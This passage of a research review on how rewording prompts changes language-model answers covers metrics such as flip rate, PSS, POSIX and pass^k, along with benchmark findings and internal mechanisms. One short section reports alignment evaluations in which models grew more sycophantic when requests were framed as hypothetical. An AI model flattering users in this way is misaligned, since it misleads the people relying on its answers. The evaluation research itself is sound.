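A change in output can affect the phrasing, the correctness of an individual answer, or the average score. A model that replies "12" to one wording of a question and "The answer is 12" to another has changed only its phrasing. If it replies "10" to the second wording, its answer has changed from right to wrong.

The average score can hide flips, as it did for the imaginary brittle systems. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a rewording turns 10 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, its accuracy is still 80%. Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's robustness to wording as

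min(reworded accuracy / original accuracy, 1)

which here is 80/80, or 1, the best possible value. A ratio below 1 does reveal something about flips. If accuracy falls by 10 points, at least 10 answers in 100 must have flipped. But a ratio of 1 doesn't rule them out.

Because the ratio is capped at 1, an agent gets no credit for doing better on reworded tasks. The cap also makes a stable agent look slightly brittle, because it excludes chance gains but not chance losses. If chance moves accuracy from 80% to 84% half the time and to 76% the other half, the capped ratio averages 0.975.

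In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found hidden flips in real models after compressing the models rather than changing the prompt. Even when accuracy stayed similar, answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right in roughly equal numbers. They recommend reporting the percentage of answers that flip, which would have been 20% in the example above.

*Sirius-Tiamat* counts any change in the chosen option as a flip, even from one wrong option to another. In this report, a flip is a change between a right and a wrong answer, so the flip rate cannot exceed the rate of changed choices.

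### Comparing several wordings

With more than two wordings, testers can summarise the changes in several ways. In the following example, a model answers four questions under four wordings, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
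| Question 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Question 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% | 75% | 25% | 56.25% |

If wording 1 is the original, the common measures give these results:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Range of accuracy | Highest minus lowest, 75% − 25% | 50 points |
| Standard deviation of accuracy | Typical distance of the four accuracies from their mean | 20.7 points |
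| Flip rate, wording 1 against wording 4 | Questions 2 and 3 flip | 50% |
| Worst-case accuracy | Only question 1 is right under every wording | 25% |
| Ratio of reworded to original accuracy | Mean of wordings 2 to 4, divided by wording 1 | 0.67 |
| PromptSensiScore | Average flip rate over all pairs of wordings | 0.29 |

The range, also called performance spread, and the standard deviation depend only on the bottom row of the grid, so they can miss flips. Suppose the results for question 3 were 0101 instead of 1010. The question would be as unstable as before, but the four accuracies would be 50%, 75%, 50% and 50%. The range would fall to 25 points and the standard deviation to 10.8. Worst-case accuracy and PromptSensiScore would not change.

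Worst-case accuracy takes the worst result for each question separately. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to open-ended requests, each in 11 wordings. Replies were scored by a judge model's estimate of how likely they were to beat one from GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 2 70B Chat scored 32.2% on the original wordings and 29.2% on average over all 11. Its score was 54.9% when only the best wording of each request was counted, and 9.4% when only the worst was. The worst wording can differ from request to request, so the 9.4% is not the score of any one style of prompt.

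Worst-case scores fall as testers add wordings, even if wording has no effect. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt, however the question is phrased. If each question is asked in 11 wordings, the model will get all 11 right for only about 9% of questions. A worst-case score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of wordings and some measure of run-to-run variation. The range of scores also tends to grow with the number of wordings.

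Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, designed PromptSensiScore (PSS) to detect changes that dataset averages hide. For one question with a set of wordings P,

S = Σ |Y(pᵢ) − Y(pⱼ)| / C(|P|, 2)

The sum runs over every pair of wordings, Y is the score under a wording, and C(|P|, 2) is the number of pairs. PSS is the average over all N questions:

PSS = (1/N) Σᵢ Sᵢ

Four wordings make six pairs. The results differ in three of those pairs for question 2, so S = 0.5, and in four for question 3, so S = 0.67. Questions 1 and 4 score 0, which gives a PSS of 0.29. This means that for a random question and two of its wordings picked at random, there is a 29% chance that the results differ. Zhuo and colleagues consider a model highly robust if its PSS is below 0.1, but add that some tasks, such as help with programming, may need more stability. When a judge grades replies between 0 and 1,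 Y is the grade and PSS is the average difference between the grades of two wordings.

### Measuring change without an answer key

Question 4 gets 0000 whether the model repeats one wrong answer or gives a new one each time. Chatterjee and colleagues object that measures based on accuracy treat these cases alike, though only the repeated answer is stable. Their index, POSIX, uses the probabilities of the replies instead. If a model gives reply yⱼ to wording xⱼ, the index measures how much the probability of that reply changes when another wording replaces xⱼ. For N wordings of one question,

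ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × |log( P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ) )|

where Lⱼ is the number of tokens in reply yⱼ, and dividing by it allows for replies of different lengths. POSIX is the average of ψ over all the questions.

Suppose a model answers "Paris" to two wordings of a question, with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.6 under the second, and that "Paris" is a single token. Both terms of the sum are |log(0.6/0.9)|, or 0.41, so their average, ψ, is also 0.41. The answer is the same, but its probability has changed by a factor of 1.5. If the second wording instead produces "Lyon", with "Paris" falling from 0.9 to 0.3 and "Lyon" rising from 0.05 to 0.6, the terms are 1.10 and 2.48, and ψ is 1.79.

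POSIX can therefore detect instability before any answer flips, and it works for open-ended writing. But it requires the probability of every reply under every wording, which many commercial services do not provide. A high value is also ambiguous because, as Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge, replies with the same meaning can have very different probabilities if they use different words. The index has no upper limit, so it is easier to use it to compare models than to decide how much instability is acceptable.

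### Repeating the same task

Two measures with similar names describe what happens when a model attempts a task several times. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each has a probability p of succeeding,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

With p = 0.9 and k = 8, pass@k is almost 100% but pass^k is only 43%.

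*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for programming problems. This suits a user who has tests that recognise a working program, because they can generate many attempts and keep one that passes. A customer who asks an airline's agent to rebook a flight gets only one attempt, and the airline needs it to work for every such customer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, for tasks like customer service.

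Two agents with the same average success rate can score very differently:

| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 60 of 100 tasks and never the other 40 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Has a 60% chance on every task | 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |

On Yao and colleagues' retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of attempts, and its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight attempts, was about 25%. If it had always solved some tasks and always failed the rest, pass^8 would have been about 61%. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks much more consistently than others.

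Testers don't know p and have to estimate both measures from n attempts with c successes. Putting c/n in place of p gives biased estimates, so Chen and colleagues and Yao and colleagues count combinations instead:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

They then average over tasks. On a single task, three successes in five attempts give a pass^2 of 3/10, because 3 of the 10 possible pairs of attempts contain two successes. Squaring 3/5 gives 0.36, which is too high on average because it can count the same successful attempt twice. The gap narrows with more attempts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses 20 attempts per task, and with 12 successes the two estimates are 0.347 and 0.36.

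The difference between pass@k and pass^k also shows how inconsistent an agent is. *E-Bench* (2026) reports both for three attempts, along with the average. For k = 3 the difference is 3p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. It is 0 if a task always succeeds or always fails, and is largest, at 0.75, when p = 0.5.

pass^k doesn't always measure pure run-to-run variation. In τ-bench another language model plays the customer and improvises its messages from fixed instructions, so the agent reads different wordings on different attempts. A low pass^k can then reflect brittleness, run-to-run variation or both.

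### Splitting the variance

Results in a grid like the one above vary partly because some questions are harder than others and partly because wording matters. Romanou and colleagues separate the two. Let pᵢ be the share of wordings under which the model gets question i right, and let a be its accuracy over the whole grid. A list of 0s and 1s with mean m has variance m(1 − m), so

total variance = a(1 − a) = a − a²

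variance within questions = mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = a − mean of pᵢ²

variance between questions = mean of (pᵢ − a)² = mean of pᵢ² − a²

The within-question and between-question parts add up to the total, a − a². Romanou and colleagues define a model's brittleness score as the within-question part divided by the total. If they test a model on several benchmarks, they sum the within-question parts and the totals separately across benchmarks before dividing.

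In the grid, 9 of the 16 answers are right, so a = 0.5625 and the total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375 = 0.246. The variance within question 2 is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and within question 3 it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Questions 1 and 4 are stable, so their variance is zero. The average within-question variance is therefore 0.109, and the remaining 0.137 is variance between questions. The brittleness share is 0.109/0.246 = 0.444, so wording accounts for 44% of the variance in the results.

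The variance within questions contains the same information as PSS. With n wordings and answers marked right or wrong, PSS is 2n/(n − 1) times that variance, which here gives 8/3 × 0.109 = 0.29. The brittleness share differs from PSS because it divides the variance within questions by the total.

### Why one run per wording is not enough

Suppose a tester asks one question in ten wordings, once each, and the model gets it right seven times. The variance within the question is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Seven of the wordings may always work and three may always fail, in which case the model is brittle. Or every wording may work 70% of the time, in which case wording has no effect and all the variation is from run to run. The tester can distinguish these possibilities only by running each wording several times and checking whether the failures stay with the same wordings. The variance then splits into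 three parts:

total = between questions + across wordings of a question + across runs of a wording

Romanou and colleagues ran each wording once, so they describe their figure for the effect of wording as an upper limit. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature 0 to reduce variation between runs, but hosted models still vary at that setting. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that rerunning the same questions typically produced more noise than the choice of questions did.

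Rabanser and colleagues measure run-to-run variation separately. They run each task five times, find the share p of runs that succeed, and average (2p − 1)² over tasks. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. Four successes in five runs give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

Averaging over more questions, wordings and runs reduces the random part of an accuracy estimate. *Hidden Measurement Error* points out that this doesn't remove the effect of a fixed choice such as the temperature or the scoring method. Testers have to report results under several settings to show how much such a choice matters.

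### Why the share can rise on easy questions

The brittleness share can go up when a model becomes more stable, because its denominator includes differences in difficulty. Imagine three tests of 100 questions. Each has some fragile questions, which the model gets right under 80% of wordings, and its results on the rest never change:

| Test | Always right | Always wrong | Fragile | Accuracy | Variance within questions | Total variance | Brittleness share |
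|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 60 | 30 | 10 | 68% | 0.016 | 0.218 | 7% |
| Easy | 90 | 0 | 10 | 98% | 0.016 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Easier | 95 | 0 | 5 | 99% | 0.008 | 0.010 | 81% |

The mixed and easy tests have the same number of fragile questions, so a rewording causes the same number of flips on average. The share rises from 7% on the mixed test to 82% on the easy test because the easy test leaves out the questions the model always got wrong, which removes most of the variance between questions. The easier test has half as many flips as the mixed test, but its share is more than ten times as high.

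The share can be high even when the questions are hard, as long as they are about equally hard for the model. If a model got every question right under exactly half of the wordings, there would be no variance between questions and the share would be 100%. Romanou and colleagues suggest that high shares on some benchmarks, including MMLU, arise because many models have reached similar levels of competence there. The share is therefore useful to benchmark designers who want to know what their scores still measure. The flip rate or PSS is more useful to a user who wants to know how often rewording a question will change whether the answer is right.

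## How much answers change with wording, and how much is due to scoring

In 2023 and 2024, researchers found that trivial changes to a prompt could shift a model's accuracy by tens of percentage points. Part of that shift came from scoring methods that failed to recognize correct answers. With better scoring, average accuracy varies much less, but individual answers still change with the prompt. Misspelt or oddly spaced questions also still lower the accuracy of strong models.

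### Early findings

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts. Each prompt held an instruction, one or five solved examples and a new item, arranged in fields such as "Passage:" and "Answer:". They varied the capitalization of the field names, the punctuation after them, the spacing between fields and the numbering of options. Across ten layouts for each of 53 tasks, the median gap between the highest and lowest accuracy was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for Llama 2 13B, was 76. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning didn't remove the effect.

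A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another, so which of two models scored higher could depend on the layout. When Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led by at least 2 points under one layout, the other led by at least 2 points under a different layout 14% of the time.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) paraphrased the instructions given to models. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the paraphrases and discarded faulty ones, leaving an average of 175 to 240 per task on two benchmarks. On one task, T0pp ranked first of 11 models under one paraphrase and ninth under another. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the score of one version of Google's Flan-T5 by 28% on average and raised that of a larger version by 46%.

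These models are long out of date, and the scoring was strict. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored models by the probabilities they gave to the tokens of the valid answers, without reading a reply. On two of their three groups of tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match with the answer key, so "The answer is yes" would fail if the key had only "yes". A new wording can make a model phrase its reply differently, and strict scoring then counts the different phrasing as an error.

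### The case that scoring is to blame

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested this explanation by scoring the same models in two ways. They used seven models (four small and open, three commercial) and six sets of questions. With help from GPT-4o, they wrote 12 templates that varied the wording of the instructions, the labels on the options and the request for a reply, but kept the questions the same.

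The rigid scoring used token probabilities for multiple-choice questions and fixed rules to extract the answer from most other replies. The alternative used Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, which was given the question and decided whether the model's reply matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005 and mean accuracy was 90%. Random guessing scores 25% on four-option questions, so the rigid method evidently failed to measure the model's ability under at least one template.

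Model rankings also became more consistent. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when every template ranks the models in the same order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On the much harder GPQA, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. Adding the three commercial models raised the GPQA correlation to 0.90, perhaps because models of clearly different ability are easier to rank.

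Human markers largely agreed with Gemini, and GPT-4o mini gave very similar results as a judge on ARC-Challenge, which suggests that using Gemini as the judge introduced few errors. Scoring can also be stable without a language model. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the fixed rules simplified each expression and checked whether it was equivalent to the correct one. Rankings there were as consistent under the rules (0.96) as under the judge.

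The experiment shows that bad scoring can make models look extremely brittle. It doesn't show how much of the brittleness reported in 2023 and 2024 came from bad scoring, because Hua and colleagues tested newer models trained to follow instructions, and several models in the layout study had no such training.

### Stable averages, unstable answers

The human markers' results also allow a check on individual answers. For each set, Hua and colleagues sampled 50 questions and had people mark one model's answers under all 12 templates. Gemma-2 supplied the answers on the multiple-choice sets and GPT-4.1 mini on the others. The last column below is a calculation from the agreement scores that the paper reports:

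| Questions | Same result under all 12 templates | Share of variance due to template |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 86% | 22% |
| OpenbookQA | 80% | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% | 30% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% | 25% |
| MATH | 68% | 20% |
| SimpleQA | 88% | 19% |
| All six together | 73% | 17% |

On 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA, the figure was 48%. Average accuracy could stay steady because the changes in correctness cancelled out. Hua and colleagues read these figures as evidence that templates barely affect correctness, which is reasonable for a benchmark average but much less convincing for someone with one hard question.

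Twelve templates give an answer many chances to flip, so the risk from a single rewording is smaller. The paper's agreement score, Fleiss' κ, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. With answers marked right or wrong,

average flip rate between two templates = (1 − κ) × 2a(1 − a)

where a is accuracy. On ARC-Challenge κ was 0.77. If Gemma-2 was right about 90% of the time on the sampled questions too, switching templates flipped about 4% of answers. On GPQA κ was 0.67, and the formula gives at most 16%, the value at an accuracy of 50%.

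The share of variance due to the template can be calculated from the same score, and for n templates it is (1 − κ)(n − 1)/n. This share is lower for the six sets combined than for any single set because combining easy and hard sets adds variance between questions. All these figures are rough because each set has only 50 questions. Some of GPT-4.1 mini's flips may also be run-to-run variation, since it is a hosted model.

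### Changing the question itself

Templates leave the question intact. Real users also misspell it, paste in stray characters or phrase it in their own way. The October 2026 version of Brittlebench, by Romanou and colleagues, makes 15 such changes, one at a time, to six sets of multiple-choice questions:

- Word-level changes include typos, deleted function words and runs of extra spaces.
- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text.
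- Added text includes a persona or an emotional appeal.
- Paraphrases, written by GPT-4o, change the vocabulary, the sentence structure or both.

The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful change in each group. The prompts contained no solved examples.

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
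| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | none |

The paper's headline figure, an average drop of up to about 21%, is the padding result for Llama 3.1 8B. Quotation marks around the text cut its accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%. Scoring may well have contributed to this drop, because each model had to put its chosen letter in a marked answer field and a program read only that field. When the prompt also contained solved examples, quotation marks lowered the same model's accuracy to 10.7%, well below chance for questions with four or five options. A model that doesn't know the answers should still score near chance, so many replies probably had no letter in the answer field.

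The word-level results for stronger models are harder to dismiss, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.49 points when one to ten spaces were inserted after about one in ten characters. It lost 4.28 points with typos and 4.56 with function words deleted. In a separate analysis of these three changes, Romanou and colleagues excluded questions where their program couldn't extract an answer. The average loss was still 2.8 points, compared with 5.1 in the main results. The separate analysis also pooled all the questions, which gave larger sets more weight and may explain part of the difference.

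The table shows the worst change in each group, so its losses are larger than a typical change would cause. Across all six word-level changes, Claude lost an average of 3.2 points and GPT-5 lost 5.5. The default typo setting also distorts text much more than ordinary typing errors do.

GPT-5's results need particular care because the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning, a setting that many evaluation teams choose to save computing but that doesn't show the model at its best. Ten very different changes, including spaces around punctuation, a persona and a paraphrase, also lowered its score by strangely similar amounts, between 3.5 and 5.7 points each, while padding barely lowered it. Spaces around punctuation lowered Claude's score by only 0.2 points. Something other than wording may have differed between GPT-5's original run and most of the altered ones, and the data can't rule this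 out because each wording was run only once. The 95% interval for GPT-5's loss from paraphrase, which reflects differences between the six sets of questions, runs from 0.69 to 12.35 points.

Applying a single wording change to one set of questions also altered the ranking of the six open-weight models 63% of the time. This figure counts any swap, even between models with almost equal scores, and two of the six differed by less than 2 points on average. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks changed the order most, with rank correlations of 0.67 and 0.63 against the original ranking, compared with 0.91 for spaces around punctuation.

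Romanou and colleagues estimate that wording accounts for about half of the variance in right and wrong answers for most of the open-weight models, and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. The human labels in *Flaw or Artifact?* imply a share of 19% to 30% within each set. That is close to the figures for the commercial models, although *Flaw or Artifact?* presents brittleness as mostly an artefact and Romanou and colleagues present it as a persistent problem.

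Damaged wording can do far more harm when the task is to write code. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, word-level changes reduced Qwen3 32B's success rate from 37.2% to 0.9%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the damage into their programs, writing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". The intended logic was often right, but the programs couldn't run. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B lost only 3.2 points from word-level changes and gained 11.8 from added text.

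### Whether reasoning helps

Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, is the only remedy for which Romanou and colleagues report results. They compared Claude Opus 4.5 with and without it on typos, deleted function words and inserted spaces:

| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original wording | Altered wording | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without chain of thought | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points |
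| With chain of thought | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points |

Chain of thought reduced the accuracy drop from altered wording by 0.41 points, a small but statistically significant effect. Even this gain is doubtful when the effect of wording is measured as a relative increase in errors. Altered wording raised the error rate from 8.0% to 10.8% without chain of thought and from 7.0% to 9.4% with it, an increase of about a third in both cases.

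One explanation is that bad wording damages the reasoning too. GPT-5 rated the written reasoning from 0 to 100, and the altered questions lowered its ratings by about 2 points on average. Reasoning with higher ratings also tended to end in the right answer. That link is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompt included the correct answer, which may have led GPT-5 to rate reasoning more highly when it reached that answer.

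### How much the instructions specify

Çelebi and Penczynski (*Much Ado about Prompting*, 2026) found that newer models were barely sensitive to format as long as the prompt fully explained the task. They had GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.5 397B and a smaller model from each family classify messages from economics experiments, for example by whether a message contained a promise. The prompts gave either one-line descriptions of the categories or the complete instructions written for human coders. The models replied in a fixed data format from which the label could be read directly, so rigid answer matching can't explain the results.

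Changing the format had a statistically significant effect on accuracy in 12 of 48 cases with the one-line descriptions, in no consistent direction, and in only 2 of 48 with complete instructions. Translating the instructions into another language and back changed accuracy by less than 1 point in every model when the prompt had no worked examples. The content of the instructions mattered far more. On one task, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 47.4% with the one-line description to 81.3% with the complete instructions.

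Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that brittleness in text classification is probably caused by vague prompts or small models. But their evidence concerns average accuracy. Their statistical test compares how many answers a prompt change corrects with how many it spoils, so it misses flips that cancel out.

They also scored only messages that two human coders had labeled the same way. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) suggests that this choice removes many unstable cases. Across 64 prompts, a model's labels generally varied more for texts on which human coders disagreed, although the strength and direction of the link differed between models. Some flips therefore happen where the correct label is debatable, and fuller instructions can reduce them by defining the categories more clearly.

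### Comparisons with people

People's answers also change with wording, so perfect stability may be an unfair standard for models. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave the same altered instructions to people and to five open models from 2023 and 2024. The tasks were to rate how offensive a text was and to name the emotion it described. For each of ten versions of the instructions, ten people labelled every text, and each model gave 100 answers per text.

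The researchers compared the distribution of labels under each altered version with the distribution under the original, using a distance that is 0 when the two are identical. The average distance was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. The higher average for people doesn't mean they were more brittle, because each version had a different group of ten people, and two such groups would disagree somewhat even with identical instructions. The variation in distance between versions is more informative. The standard deviation was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models, whose distances ranged from 0.02 after a minor change of conjunction to 0.57 after a change in the rating scale.

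Li and colleagues conclude that typos and label order affect people less than models. That is plausible, but chance differences between groups of ten could also hide small effects in people. Pooled over all the texts, the human labels shifted significantly for five of nine altered versions in the offensiveness task and three of nine in the emotion task. Reversing the labels affected people in one task, and typos in the labels affected them in the other. An instruction to be careful changed people's emotion labels but barely affected the models. Some versions replaced the labels altogether, which changes the task, so a shift there isn't brittleness in either people or models.

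Newer models look more stable than people on a different kind of question. Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, had nine models answer surveys in place of people. On questions about values, people gave the same answer to different paraphrases about 85% of the time. Llama 4 Scout did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, did so every time.

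Much of the human variation may not come from wording. When a personality questionnaire repeated an item word for word, people gave the same answer only about 73% of the time. Models could be less consistent than people in other respects. Reversing the options of a question about interest in politics lowered the share of people choosing a particular answer by about 4.4 points. The share changed by 0.3 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 10.6 points for Mistral Small. Chidichimo and colleagues treat too much consistency as an error because they want models to imitate survey respondents. The same consistency would be welcome in a model that gives medical or legal information, if the answers were right.

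### Wording in alignment evaluations

Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for instance whether it lies under pressure. As with tests of accuracy, a low rate of lying under one prompt may not hold under another. In a five-day project in mid-2026, a small team looked for such effects in 14 models, using tests of honesty, sycophancy and attempts at persuasion. The team had GPT-4o mini rewrite each prompt in 26 ways, with changes ranging from format to tone and framing.

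The team ran each original prompt 20 times to get a baseline for run-to-run variation. In the sycophancy test, rewording changed almost all the models' scores by more than this baseline. The same was true of most models in the other two tests, but less clearly. The scores didn't change in a consistent direction, and more capable models weren't generally steadier. The clearest pattern was that presenting a request as hypothetical increased sycophancy. This effect was smaller in more capable models, though a few weak Llama models accounted for most of that trend.

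This evidence is weak because the project used only seven original prompts, ran each reworded version four times, and relied on other language models to score the replies. A hypothetical framing may also change what the user is asking, which could make a different reply appropriate. The results justify testing several wordings in alignment evaluations, but they are too noisy to show how much published scores would change.

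### Which disagreements are about facts

Several of these studies seem to conflict because they address different questions. *Flaw or Artifact?* shows that average scores and rankings, which matter to benchmark designers, often stay stable with sound scoring. The human labels in the same paper show that many individual answers still change when the prompt is reworded, which matters to a user relying on one answer. The effect also depends on which part of the prompt changes. Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 0.38 points from the worst paraphrase but 6.49 from inserted spaces, so it can be robust to new phrasing and still be vulnerable to damaged text.

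Whether a badly formatted reply counts as a failure depends on who or what receives it. A person can read "The second option is correct" as easily as "B", but a program that expects a single letter may stop working. This instability is therefore a real problem for the program's owner, even if a judge would mark both replies correct.

The comparisons with people also measure different things. Li and colleagues measured how instructions shift the labels of whole groups, while Chidichimo and colleagues measured whether respondents repeat their own answers. A group's labels can stay steady overall even if its members answer inconsistently, so both results can be true.

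Other disagreements concern facts. No one knows how much of the 76-point difference in Llama 2 13B's accuracy came from scoring by token probability. The effect of paraphrase on strong models is also unsettled. GPT-5 lost about 5 points from each of the three kinds of paraphrase in Brittlebench, whereas GPT-5.4 changed by less than 1 point in the classification study. The two studies tested different models, and Brittlebench paraphrased the questions while the classification study paraphrased the instructions. Running GPT-5 several times on both the original and the paraphrased questions would show whether its loss was larger than the normal variation between runs.

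Researchers also disagree about whether larger models are less brittle. Li and colleagues found Llama 3.3 70B the steadiest of their five models, and Çelebi and Penczynski also found larger models steadier. Romanou and colleagues reject the idea that scale solves the problem. In their results, the effect of size seems to depend on the type of change. The worst padding lowered accuracy by 21.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 10.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B. But the worst word-level change lowered accuracy by between 6 and 10 points for every model, from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to GPT-5.

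## Why a small change of wording can change the answer

A language model turns a prompt into tokens, the tokens into vectors (lists of numbers) and the vectors into logits (scores for each possible next token). Changing a single letter can affect every step, and no step checks whether two prompts mean the same thing. The answer changes if the shift in the logits erases the top answer's lead.

### From a typo to the logits

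The word "numbers" has its own token, but the model receives the misspelling "nubmers" in pieces such as "n", "ub" and "mers". The network therefore starts from different embeddings. Attention carries the difference to later positions, and each layer can shrink or enlarge it on the way to the logits.

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) traced this process in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took 677 school mathematics problems and either swapped the characters' names or changed how the numbers were written, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". The answers to between 29% and 45% of the problems changed from right to wrong. Some of these changes may be formatting failures, since the models had to put their answers after a special marker.

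The researchers then applied each model's final matrix to the vectors of earlier layers, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. In Mistral 7B, the predictions for the two wordings differed about 1.7 times as much for flipped problems as for stable ones at layer 4, and 9.9 times as much at the last layer. The gap at the last layer is expected, because a flip means that the outputs differ. The early gap is more informative, but the growth of the difference from layer to layer predicted only moderately well which problems flipped, with an AUROC of 0.68 at best.

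They also copied vectors from the original run into the altered run, one layer at a time. In Llama 3 8B, this restored the right answer on 43 of 60 flipped problems. It worked on only 3 of 60 in Mistral 7B and none in Qwen2.5 7B, which suggests that the effect of the rewording is spread over many layers in those two models.

A change of style can have an effect even when every word is intact. *PSF-Med* (2026) examined 158 cases in which MedGemma 4B, a medical model from Google, changed its yes-or-no answer about a chest X-ray after the question was paraphrased. The internal features that changed most repeatedly included one that is active for formal clinical language and inactive for casual phrasing. This feature may only reflect the change of style, so the finding doesn't prove that it changed the answer.

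### A narrow lead and a wide one

Suppose only two answers are in contention, and call the difference between their logits the lead. Softmax gives the top answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−lead)). The table shows what happens if a rewording shifts the logits by 0.3 against the top answer:

| Lead before | Probability before | Lead after | Probability after | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | −0.1 | 48% | Changes |
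| 3 | 95% | 2.7 | 94% | Stays the same |

The first change is abrupt only because greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit, however small its lead. With sampling, the program would give the first answer in 55% of runs before the rewording and 48% after it. With greedy decoding, the first answer's share drops from 100% to 0%.

If this account is right, answers with a narrow lead should change more often. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested this with 41 open models and 12 sets of multiple-choice questions. The researchers asked each question several times, rotating the options so that each appeared once in every position. They then compared pairs of questions, one whose answer changed and one whose answer didn't. In a typical combination of model and question set, the question whose answer changed had the smaller gap between its top two options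 in the original order 85% of the time. The figure was still 70% when they compared changing answers only with answers that were always wrong, so the gap doesn't just separate hard questions from easy ones. The researchers leave open whether a narrow lead causes the changes. It can't be the whole explanation, because the size of the shift also varies from question to question.

### Preferences for letters and positions

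A model may favour an option because of its letter or position, regardless of its content. Ok and colleagues describe this preference as an amount added to the score of whichever option has the favoured letter. In one of their examples, Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, with heat, light, solar and electrical as the options. It chose A in all four rotations of the options, so it was right only when A was heat.

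In two of the other rotations, heat had 44% of the probability and the wrong option at A had 56%, a lead of 0.24 for the wrong option. A lead of 0.5 for heat on content and a bonus of 0.74 for the letter A would produce exactly this result. The bonus makes the answer look safe when heat is at A, but counts against heat when another option is there.

Large recent models tend to have weaker preferences for particular answer positions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D. When the models answered directly, accuracy varied between positions by 15.3 points for Qwen3 1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Solved examples in the prompt can add another preference, and five of them raised the range for Qwen3 1.7B to 56.9 points. Without examples, asking the models to think step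 by step lowered the range to 5.1 points for Qwen3 1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but left it at 3.6 for GPT-5.2. The range also depended on language, and on Chinese questions GPT-5.2's was 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning.

The same study placed the document containing the answer at different positions among 20 documents. Most models did better when it came at the beginning or end than in the middle, though GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by less than 3 points.

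Researchers disagree about whether models prefer an option mainly because of its letter or its position, according to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models. Rotating the options can't settle this if the first option is always labelled A, because letter and position then change together.

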